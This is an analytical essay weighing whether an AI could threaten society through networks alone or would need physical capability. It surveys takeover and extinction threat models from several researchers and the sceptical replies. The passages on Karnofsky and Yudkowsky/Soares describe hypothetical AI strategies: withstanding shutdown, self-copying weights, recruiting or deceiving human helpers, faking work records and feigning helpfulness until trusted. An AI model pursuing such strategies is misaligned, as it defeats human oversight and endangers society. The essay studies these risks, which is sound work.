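# Could an AI threaten society through online disruption alone, or would it need physical capability?

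## What the question is and what would count as an answer

People who study AI risk disagree about whether an AI could threaten a society through computers and networks alone, or would first need some way to act on physical objects. Some think an AI with only an internet connection could cripple a country or even take it over. Others think it could do little lasting harm until it could handle objects, keep people from switching it off, and maintain the machines it runs on. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "threaten", which can cover anything from a week of disrupted imports to human extinction. An answer therefore has to specify an outcome and the abilities an AI would need to cause it.

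The AI systems under discussion are hypothetical. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that current systems lack the capabilities for "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Their evidence stops in December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, repeats their judgement rather than independently checking it, and adds a warning that evidence for the component skills is growing.

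The question is also about what an AI could do (its capability), not what it would tend to do (its propensity). Researchers study the two separately. An AI might cause harm because training gave it goals that nobody intended or because a person told it to, and most of the practical obstacles are the same in both cases, although a person could also do physical tasks for it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, made the same distinction when he studied human extinction with an engineer and a mathematician. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an attempt by an AI could succeed.

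### What an AI model is, physically

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of one connection between simple processing units in a network loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Developers produce the weights by training, in which software passes a huge number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI".

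The file containing a model's weights does nothing until someone or something loads it onto suitable chips and supplies them with electricity. Anyone or anything with both the weights and the chips can run the model, so an AI could in principle copy itself by sending its weights to another suitable computer and starting itself there. Researchers call this self-replication. An AI agent is a running model that a developer has connected to tools so that it takes actions on a computer over many steps toward a goal. Agents are the kind of system that matters for this question.

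Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, describes a standard rack from the chip company NVIDIA. The rack is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. These processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes and around ten times the draw of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building expel it.

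A data centre is a group of buildings full of such racks. Epoch AI estimated that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI, would use as much electricity as the city of Seattle, cost $32 billion to build and equip, and take a few thousand workers about two years to build. The 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. The record for the power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

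The electricity comes from the public grid, from gas-fired plants on the site, or from both. Diesel generators supply power when those sources fall short. The plans for one site in Project Rainier, a venture of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of these generators. American pollution permits effectively limit diesel to short periods, since gigawatt-scale generation could reach the emissions threshold within a few hours. An AI that ignored this legal limit would still need someone to deliver the fuel.

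An AI model running in a Texas data center can act over the network on a computer in Tokyo almost as readily as on one next door. By Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a current model needs roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. But the model's hardware stays where the builders put it, and anyone with satellite images can find the data center by its rows of chillers.

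People work at every layer of the supply chain behind AI systems. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discussed some of their jobs. Technicians in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working in a fab, a factory that makes computer chips, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Other workers climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable, or dig raw materials out of mines in Chile. Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, but she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count them.

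### The four capabilities in dispute

The physical account gives the disagreement its shape, because each of the capabilities in dispute touches a different part of it.

Online disruption means breaking into, corrupting or blocking computer systems and what depends on them, such as payments, bookings, records and communications. Few people dispute that AI has some of this capability, but they disagree about how much. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations.

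Manipulating objects means moving, repairing, building or destroying them. An AI might do this with robots or get people to do it. Much of the dispute is about whether getting people to do it counts as physical capability, and how far an AI could rely on them.

Withstanding shutdown covers any way an AI makes it harder for people to stop it. It could hide, copy its weights to unmonitored computers, or become so useful that nobody is willing to do without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Anyone who controls a building's power supply can turn off the chips inside, but it is harder to know which buildings to turn off and to get all their owners to agree.

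Building the hardware that runs AI is the most demanding of the four. It starts with replacing worn-out parts in a data centre and extends to mines, chip factories and power stations. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could keep running and multiplying on their own machines after every human had died.

These capabilities become harder to separate over time. An AI that has to survive one afternoon of attempts to switch it off may only need to stay hidden. To survive for twenty years, it would need spare parts and a way to install them, because chips fail and cables break.

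### Four outcomes

Costly disruption is harm that people can put right. Money and time are gone, perhaps a great deal of both, but services come back.

Lasting collapse of essential services means that electricity, water, food distribution, payments or medical care fail across a society and people can't restore them for months or years. The size of the initial disruption doesn't determine whether an event becomes a lasting collapse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the hypothetical example of a highly optimised global supply chain in which a minor disruption sets off feedback loops that collapse the whole system. Chin sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political and social order. A lasting collapse in a large country would plausibly reach that threshold, but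 three days without imports would not.

Takeover means that AI systems hold decisive power over a society and people can no longer reverse it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts Bengio and colleagues' fuller definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the impossible cases count as takeovers here. Some cases are still unclear, such as a government that follows an AI's advice on every decision but could in theory stop. In an essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra preferred self-sufficiency to takeover as a forecasting target, partly because what counts as takeover is so confusing.

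Takeover is a separate outcome from collapse, not just a more severe form of it, because an AI could take over while the electricity stayed on. The two outcomes also conflict to some extent, since an AI that runs on the public grid would cut off its own power if it brought the grid down.

Extinction means that every human being dies, which is a far more extreme outcome than collapse. Vermeer points out that a pathogen with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. His team thought that even launching all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely not cause extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but that they could not rule it out. By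 their account, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the danger, be able to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and be able to keep operating without human support.

The table sets the outcomes against the capabilities. "Manipulating objects" includes doing so through people.

| Outcome | Is online disruption enough by itself? | Does it take manipulating objects? | Does it take withstanding shutdown? | Does it take building AI hardware? |
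|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly disruption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lasting collapse of essential services | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Takeover | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Extinction | No | Yes | Yes, for long enough to finish | Yes, if the AI is to survive it |

The dispute over whether an online attack could cause lasting collapse is about how long repairs would take. If engineers can restore a system from backups, the outage ends soon after the attack does, so an AI would have to keep running and attacking to prolong it. If the attack breaks equipment that takes a year to replace, switching off the AI won't restore service.

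In the takeover row, the "yes" follows from the definition, because a takeover must be irreversible and people can reverse an AI's rule if they can switch it off. Online disruption alone therefore never amounts to a takeover, however bad it gets. The definition doesn't settle whether the AI would need machines of its own. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Lee grants that a model could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry them out, but he doesn't think the people would put up with it.

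The condition in the last cell reflects an AI's dependence on people. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make its chips would destroy the system that sustains it. An AI indifferent to its own survival could accept that, but Vermeer's team expected that even such an AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse, and so would need to run without human support for at least a while.

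### Three readings of "digital alone"

The claim that an AI could do something "by digital means alone" can mean any of three things. In the strictest sense, the AI changes data but has no physical effect, so no machine does anything it shouldn't. A looser sense lets the AI control machines that are already connected to a network, through industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as power stations, pipelines and cranes. The loosest sense also lets it act through people, whom it might pay, deceive or threaten over the internet.

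A shutdown at Australian ports shows how much the choice matters. In November 2023 the port operator DP World found intruders in its Australian computer systems and disconnected its ports from the internet as a precaution, which halted operations. The company handles about 40% of the country's container trade, and DW's *DP World ports in Australia reopen after cyber attack* (2023) reported that the halt lasted three days. Published accounts give no sign of broken equipment. According to The Conversation, DP World could still unload containers from ships, and the problem was with the trucks.

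On the strictest reading of the question, about the most an AI could do at a port is stop goods from moving until technicians trust the computers again. In an earlier case that looks similar, a May 2020 attack on the computers of Shahid Rajaee, a major Iranian port, caused truck jams and shipping delays but no substantial or lasting damage, Firstpost reported. The intelligence officials who gave that account attributed the attack to Israel and described it as a deliberately small operation meant to send a message, so it is poor evidence of the most damage such an attack could do.

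Now suppose the intruder is an AI and it reaches the crane controls. If it can topple a crane, the port has to wait for a new one, and removing the intruder from the computers won't shorten the wait. Whether an outsider could do this depends on how the cranes are wired and what safety devices they have. Suppose instead that the AI hires someone to damage a crane with no network connection. A firewall can't prevent that, but the plan depends on a stranger who may refuse, do the job badly or call the police. The same stranger might be just as useful to the AI for repairs.

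A "digital-only threat" includes corrupted records and hijacked cranes, because in both cases the AI uses only networked computers. It excludes sabotage by people the AI hires. Someone who includes hired saboteurs will attribute far more power to an internet connection than someone who excludes them, even if the two agree on every fact.

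## The case that an internet connection is enough

Some of the people most worried about AI think that lacking a body would barely slow down a capable AI. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that being on an internet-connected computer "isn't much of a limitation". Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. So did Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*.

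These writers think an internet connection is enough to start with, because an AI could use it to recruit people or acquire property, robots or weapons for the physical part. None of them thinks it could do everything online, so most of what they describe isn't a digital-only threat. They disagree with the sceptics mostly about how hard it would be to get physical capability, and much less about whether a takeover would need any.

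The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Money, messages and code already move people and machines. This is an observation.
2. Some people get a great deal done in the physical world without doing any of it themselves, including heads of government and crime bosses in prison. This is also an observation.
3. An AI could do whatever a person can do from a computer. Today's systems can do part of that. The argument assumes one that can do all of it, for months, while people try to stop it.
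4. An AI could run as many copies at once. Developers already run many copies of a model. The argument assumes that each copy would be as able as a skilled person and that the copies would cooperate.
5. So having no body is a weak limit.

### Acting through a screen

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can affect the world outside its owner's servers as soon as it can talk to users, because it can get people to help by asking, paying, tricking or blackmailing them. They give some early examples. Language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised.

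These cases are real but small. The people who went to the parade lost an evening, and the GPT-4o users wanted a product they liked. Nobody had to do anything illegal, dangerous or tedious, or keep up the effort for a year. The examples show that text from a model can get a crowd to act, which few people doubt. Researchers have other evidence on how well AI systems hire and persuade people.

The comparison with remote workers is stronger. A person working from home can place orders, sign contracts and direct contractors in another country, and so could an AI with the same skills and access. Karnofsky points out that nobody has to show up in person to rent server time from a company like Amazon. An AI could impersonate a customer, sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency.

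Bengio puts more weight on persuasion. AI systems can already produce credible text, images and video, and he thinks they might learn from their conversations how best to influence people's emotions and beliefs. He expects that an AI with no robotic body could "wreak havoc" this way. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he argued that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous even if it had to go through people for every physical act and didn't surpass them at everything. Global News summarised the preconditions for his scenario as goals to pursue and some access to the world, and convincing one person online to act would count as access.

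Robots are another route. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, so a sufficiently smart AI could take over robot bodies by hacking them or deceiving their owners. They also suspect that AI companies might put their models in charge of fleets of robots. Both possibilities depend on whether robots are physically good enough, a factual question that arguments about intelligence can't settle.

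### Many copies at once

Karnofsky's main contribution is to show that the argument doesn't need superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond people at practically every intellectual task. He assumes an AI that can do almost anything a person can do remotely, but no better. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first one already has enough chips to run a great many copies.

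His figures come from a report in which Cotra estimated how much computing a transformative AI would need. He assumes that training takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and research how to run more copies on the same chips.

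The total depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using that estimate and changing nothing else reduces the total to 30 million copies. (He notes that using all of the central estimates would raise the total, but they describe an AI that arrives later.) Thirty million is still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, but it does assume that each copy can do the whole job. If a system reliably gets stuck at one step of a plan, 300 million copies of it will probably get stuck there too.

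Bengio expects copying to make an AI more intelligent as well as more numerous. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally become more intelligent than a person, partly because its copies on many computers could pool what they learned. Software that trains one network across many machines already does something like this. He infers only that somebody could build a superintelligent AI with its own goals, and that it could be catastrophic if those goals left out human well-being. In a statement on the US Senate's website, Bengio named self-replication and deception as strategies that a powerful AI could use.

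Karnofsky illustrates the danger of AIs without bodies by asking readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming. But the comparison leaves out the most obvious response to such AIs, which is to cut their power. The AIs would run on chips in our buildings, while the imagined humans would have their own power stations out of our reach.

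### A place safe from shutdown

Karnofsky argues that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without anyone switching them off. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent the property in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary human business. Alternatively, the AIs might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work. If armed forces already relied on AI to operate drones, the AIs might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

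A headquarters could then grow by earning money and buying more computers and factories, until it had enough weapons and human allies that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky doesn't think deliberately keeping the number of AIs low would help much in a world full of rentable chips, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI might break into a few servers, recruit a few allies and rent more computing with its earnings, and to outsiders this could look like people running a trading firm.

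Karnofsky calls this account "necessarily speculative" and offers it as a set of examples. Many of its parts are ordinary, since people rent buildings through intermediaries and fake records all the time, but nobody has observed an AI doing all of it in sequence without being caught. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in such a pathway doesn't automatically support the rest. Showing that an AI can rent a warehouse therefore doesn't show that it can cause a permanent catastrophe. On their account, anyone who predicts one has to explain separately how the harm spreads, why attempts to intervene fail and why people can't recover.

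Karnofsky has since qualified parts of the case. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic, for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from coordination, because AIs at different companies might not work together. But if almost all of them did try to take over, he thought people would be in serious trouble, even if the AIs had different reasons. He also found cyberattacks the least compelling of the commonly cited AI risks. He said that remote attacks on critical infrastructure had historically done very little harm, and that operators generally restarted the affected systems by hand within a few hours. The interviewer said Karnofsky also thought persuasion was somewhat overrated.

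Those concessions are awkward for the argument, since code and messages are two of its three levers. But the strategy Karnofsky emphasised in the interview hardly uses them. He suggested that an AI's best plan might be to do nothing wrong and stay helpful and honest while people gave it more and more responsibility, until it was writing everyone's code and running most of the economy. It wouldn't need a secret headquarters, because people would willingly hand over the computers and machines.

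### The comparison with human leaders

The argument is intuitively appealing largely because powerful people rarely do physical work themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The argument is that if a prisoner can have things stolen, built or burned down, so can a program in a data centre.

But a jailed boss usually built his organisation before he went to jail. People outside know him, owe him money or are afraid of him, and his lieutenants can punish anyone who ignores an order. A head of government inherits an army, a tax office, and laws that tell officials whose instructions count. Without those institutions, either would have little power over the people they telephoned. Even with them, both depend on subordinates who can refuse, and leaders fall when enough people do. The crime boss's example shows that someone in confinement can do lasting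 harm, but the state he defies still holds him.

A defender of the argument can reply that an AI could pay institutions for their services instead of inheriting institutions of its own. Banks, couriers and contract manufacturers take orders from strangers every day, and they don't need to admire or fear the customer. The reply is good but limited, because these businesses belong to the society the AI is working against. They would serve it only while nobody knew what it was, and a bank could freeze its accounts once somebody found out. An AI that crashed the payment system would also lose its own means of paying people.

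The better reply is that people can refuse to take part in a plot only if they realise there is one. Bengio compares AI systems to corporations, whose employees may not see what the whole organisation does. He asks readers to imagine something smarter than the largest corporation that either needs no people to act or uses people who don't understand what they are contributing to. Karnofsky similarly imagines workers unknowingly manufacturing robots with hidden back doors, through which AIs could later take control.

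An AI could divide a project so that one person rents a building, another installs equipment and a third signs for deliveries. Each job would be legal and routine. It could also manage more helpers than a human boss has time for, by assigning a copy of itself to each one and replacing anyone who refused.

Dividing a project among workers who don't know its purpose seems plausible if the project is short and made up of ordinary-looking jobs. It seems less plausible when a job is suspicious however small the AI makes it, or when the work needs judgement. Workers who don't know what a machine is for can't tell if they have installed it wrongly, so the AI would have to specify and check everything remotely. The comparison with companies also has a weakness, because managers see much more than a fragment of the work, and employees sometimes work out what is going on and tell a regulator or a journalist.

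Secrecy would also stop helping at some point. If an AI openly ruled a country, the people who kept the power stations running would know they were working for it. Being able to trick a few hundred contractors before taking power wouldn't guarantee that these workers would carry on.

### A few helpers and a laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a much stronger claim, that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" rather than robots or a large workforce. In their scenario, the assistants would make the first generation of some new microscopic machinery, which would then copy itself and build whatever the AI wanted. If so, most of the objections about subordinates and institutions would be much weaker, since the AI would only have to keep two people cooperative for a while.

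*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* bases its case for microscopic self-copying machines on living things. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight, copy themselves, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Every living cell contains ribosomes, tiny structures that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions, much as a general-purpose factory might. So microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves are certainly possible.

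Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that an intelligent designer could do far better than biology. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, and it can't start over. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet in total, because its route made sense in fish. Engineers don't have these limits, and their aircraft carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as any bird can.

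Yudkowsky and Soares use engineering calculations to estimate how much better than biology tiny machines could be. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines built by moving atoms directly into place. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from his conservative figures that tiny factories of this kind could double in number every hour. In 1998, Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Nobody has built either, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design might well fail. Chemists have also objected to Drexler's work, arguing among other things that a tool able to place atoms so precisely would have to be very like an enzyme, one of the proteins that already control reactions in cells.

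Even if the calculations are right, they show only that physics allows such machines. The stronger claim is that an AI could get them built soon, with a small laboratory and a few assistants. Yudkowsky and Soares call this their "best guess", because the engineering looks to them like mostly a thinking problem and they think testing shouldn't take very long. Some caution is suggested by one of their own examples, the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the books in the world could fit into a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. They cite this as a triumph of reasoning from physical limits, and Feynman was right about the direction of progress. But they also note that storage devices still haven't reached that density, more than sixty years later.

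One objection is that experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same supplement, concedes part of this with a comparison. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the riding to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. That hour stands for the experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a better thinker can shorten those too, by getting more out of existing data, running many tests in parallel or building faster equipment.

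Their example is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, after methods had improved, so clever people did speed up the slow part, but the project still took thirteen years. An AI might do far better, but the example doesn't show whether the work would take weeks or a decade. If it took a decade, the AI would have to keep its helpers and its secret throughout.

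Critics have also objected to the style of argument. A review in the American law and security publication Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because it remains open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of a company working to automate jobs with AI, wrote in November 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three have a commercial interest in the book being wrong, and nobody can collect direct evidence about a superintelligence that doesn't exist. But their complaint fits the laboratory claim fairly well. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* identifies a similar gap in the whole discussion, which has examined in depth how good AIs might become but has hardly considered how hard particular technologies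 would be to develop. It proposes starting by choosing one technology, defining it concretely and stating what the AIs can do, including which physical tools they have.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their wider case doesn't depend on self-replicating machinery. They think a superintelligence would win without it, and the takeover story in their book deliberately leaves it out. Without such machinery, though, the AI would have to rely on existing factories and their workers until it could replace both.

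## The case that physical capability is the limit

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for his newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee divides their argument into three claims: people are on course to build AI with superhuman intelligence, such AI will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power for good. Sceptics outside the AI industry mostly doubt that superhuman AI is coming soon. Lee thinks AI may well become smarter than people, and that people should take the prospect seriously now. He thinks the claim about physical power is the weakest.

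AI Impacts and a team at RAND also see physical limits on what an AI could do. AI Impacts points out that AI systems need people to keep them running, and the RAND team found that killing everyone is very hard. The three arguments rule out different outcomes, and none rules out all the serious ones.

### Power rests on people and materials

Lee's main historical evidence comes from the Second World War. The physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park helped the Allies win, but Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing never gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge, because only a government could enrich the uranium or intercept the German messages. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* notes that thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, hundreds more built the codebreaking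 machines in several factories, and hundreds of women operated them. It contrasts this workforce with a film about Turing, which shows him working with about six mathematicians.

These scientists weren't trying to seize power, so the fact that they didn't get it is weak evidence about whether an AI that tried would succeed. The history is better evidence of how much work it takes to turn a clever idea into something that wins a war.

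Lee applied the same reasoning to Karnofsky's scenario in a discussion with readers of Understanding AI. Suppose the AIs have a trillion dollars and the virtual manpower of a million workers, and want to build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The factory's workers will figure out what they are building, and some will report it. A deserted Pacific island has no neighbours, but it also has no port or airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could secretly produce a lot of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war also requires heavy equipment, which has to be built at larger sites.

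This is a good answer to the idea of a secret robot army, but it is less convincing against an AI that uses what other people have already built. One reader suggested that an AI inside an Amazon warehouse's computers could ship anything to anyone, and that one inside Google Maps could misdirect huge numbers of drivers. Lee answered that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. His doubt about takeover is reasonable, but it does not rule out extensive disruption.

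He also agreed with another reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy is to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, so the limit he describes is partly a policy that lasts only as long as people follow it. The patient AI that Karnofsky described in his 2025 interview would behave well until people abandoned that policy.

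Lee doesn't think greater intelligence would make up for the AI's lack of resources. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Its opponents could also ask other AI systems for help. Lee expects rival companies to match any leading model within a few months, so the best AI would face people advised by the second-best. This assumes the other systems give honest advice. In Karnofsky's worst case, almost all AI systems were trying to take over.

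### Why machines spread slowly

An AI that couldn't recruit enough people might wait for robots. Lee expects a long wait, largely because of what he has seen as a reporter. He told Cotra that six years earlier he had visited George Mason University to see delivery robots run by a company called Starship. Each was a box on wheels that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

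Lee can't say exactly why, but he doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. He guesses that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunches doesn't bring in much money.

Lee draws a similar lesson from Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Ten years earlier, its software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The software now basically works, but Lee expects Waymo to need years more to build its fleet and get regulators' approval. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable machines.

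Both companies were commercially cautious, and two companies are a small sample. Starship grew slowly partly because the business wasn't very profitable. Owners who expected an enormous profit, or a government that felt threatened, might accept costs that Starship couldn't. Cotra also thinks today's humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make thousands of existing machines useful fairly suddenly. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

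New inventions need testing as well as manufacturing. Lee supports this with Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument that nobody, however clever, can predict in detail what evolution or the training of an AI will produce. Yet they guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design custom life forms. Lee thinks living things are too complex for that, so even a brilliant designer would have to run slow experiments and would often be surprised.

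Lee used rockets to make this point in another exchange with readers of Understanding AI. A million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Any simulation simplifies the world, and engineers check those simplifications by comparing the results with a real test. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification. A reader objected that engineers don't build trial skyscrapers and watch them collapse. That's true, and it suggests that the need for testing depends on how much people already know. Engineers have more than a century of experience with steel-framed towers and none with self-copying microscopic factories. Lee's argument is therefore much stronger against the laboratory scenario than against the mass production of a robot that already works.

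Even where robots spread, Lee expects them and people to keep making each other more useful for a long time. For most tasks, a company can already buy a simple machine that does 90% of the job if a person brings it the box of parts. That is usually cheaper than a humanoid robot that can fetch the box itself. So he expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest.

The remaining work would be spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile, so nobody could gather all such workers in one town. Cotra suggested that an AI population might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots, while Lee thought the number of people could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions. The world's workforce is about 3.5 billion people, so 1% of it would be 35 million. An AI that depended on that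 many people couldn't easily keep them all from finding out what was happening or force them all to work.

Lee said he would take it as a sign that he was wrong if factories started making large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoid robots. Even robots with poor hands would count, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

Lee's argument is strongest against extinction and against a takeover in which the AI has to build its own army or workforce. Even in those cases it predicts only a delay, since he gives just a 10 or 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. It has almost no bearing on costly disruption, which needs no robots. It may even make a lasting collapse more plausible, because if physical things are slow to build and repair, people would also wait a long time to replace wrecked power equipment.

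### An AI that killed its maintainers

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts took that scenario literally, considered what would happen to the AI afterwards, and concluded that both sides would lose.

The argument is that an AI depends on people to keep its hardware running. People run the power stations that supply its electricity, and they make and install replacements for the many parts of the grid that can break. Graphics processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step relies on a few key companies in different parts of the world, and much of the expertise exists only in engineers' heads. If an AI killed all these people in a society like today's, it would probably doom itself.

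The electricity would presumably fail long before the chips did. But five to seven years isn't a firm upper limit either, since an AI with the world's chips to itself could run a few and keep the rest as spares, though something would still have to install them. A reader commented that the essay leaves out partial fixes like this because it doesn't approach the problem from the AI's side. The reader accepted that an AI would need living people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

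AI Impacts thinks an AI might be able to learn to do all this work before killing anyone, but that it would have to practise, because otherwise its future would depend on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would help a great deal but wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still have to learn a trade. People would also find it much easier to notice an AI making its own chips or running its own grid than lying about its goals.

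The claim about detection looks weaker now that companies are trying to automate this work. Cotra expects them to train AI systems on the valuable physical tasks that limit chip production, because more chips mean more profit. An AI could then practise openly, at its owners' expense, without raising suspicion. AI Impacts anticipates something like this when it warns that people might ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, a request it calls obviously dangerous.

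The AI might instead force or persuade the necessary workers to carry on until it could replace them. AI Impacts replies that it would need all of these workers, in many countries, which is much harder than winning over a small group it had picked. The AI would also then be trying to rule living workers, which is a different scenario from one in which everyone dies at once.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the usual reason for expecting an AI to kill everyone is that it has long-term goals and wants resources to pursue them, and such an AI has to survive. An AI without such goals has less reason to kill anyone. AI Impacts accepts that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might too.

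This argument is more about motive than capability. A far-sighted AI would have a strong reason not to kill everyone before it can look after itself, and a reason to avoid bringing down the grid. These reasons don't apply to a person who uses an AI as a weapon and doesn't care what happens to the AI. The argument also doesn't rule out takeover, since an AI that needs engineers could try to govern them.

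### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer's team at RAND analysed how an AI might exploit each of three threats that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and whether the result could kill everybody. Their hypothesis was that AI could not be shown to be an extinction threat, so a single convincing scenario would have disproved it.

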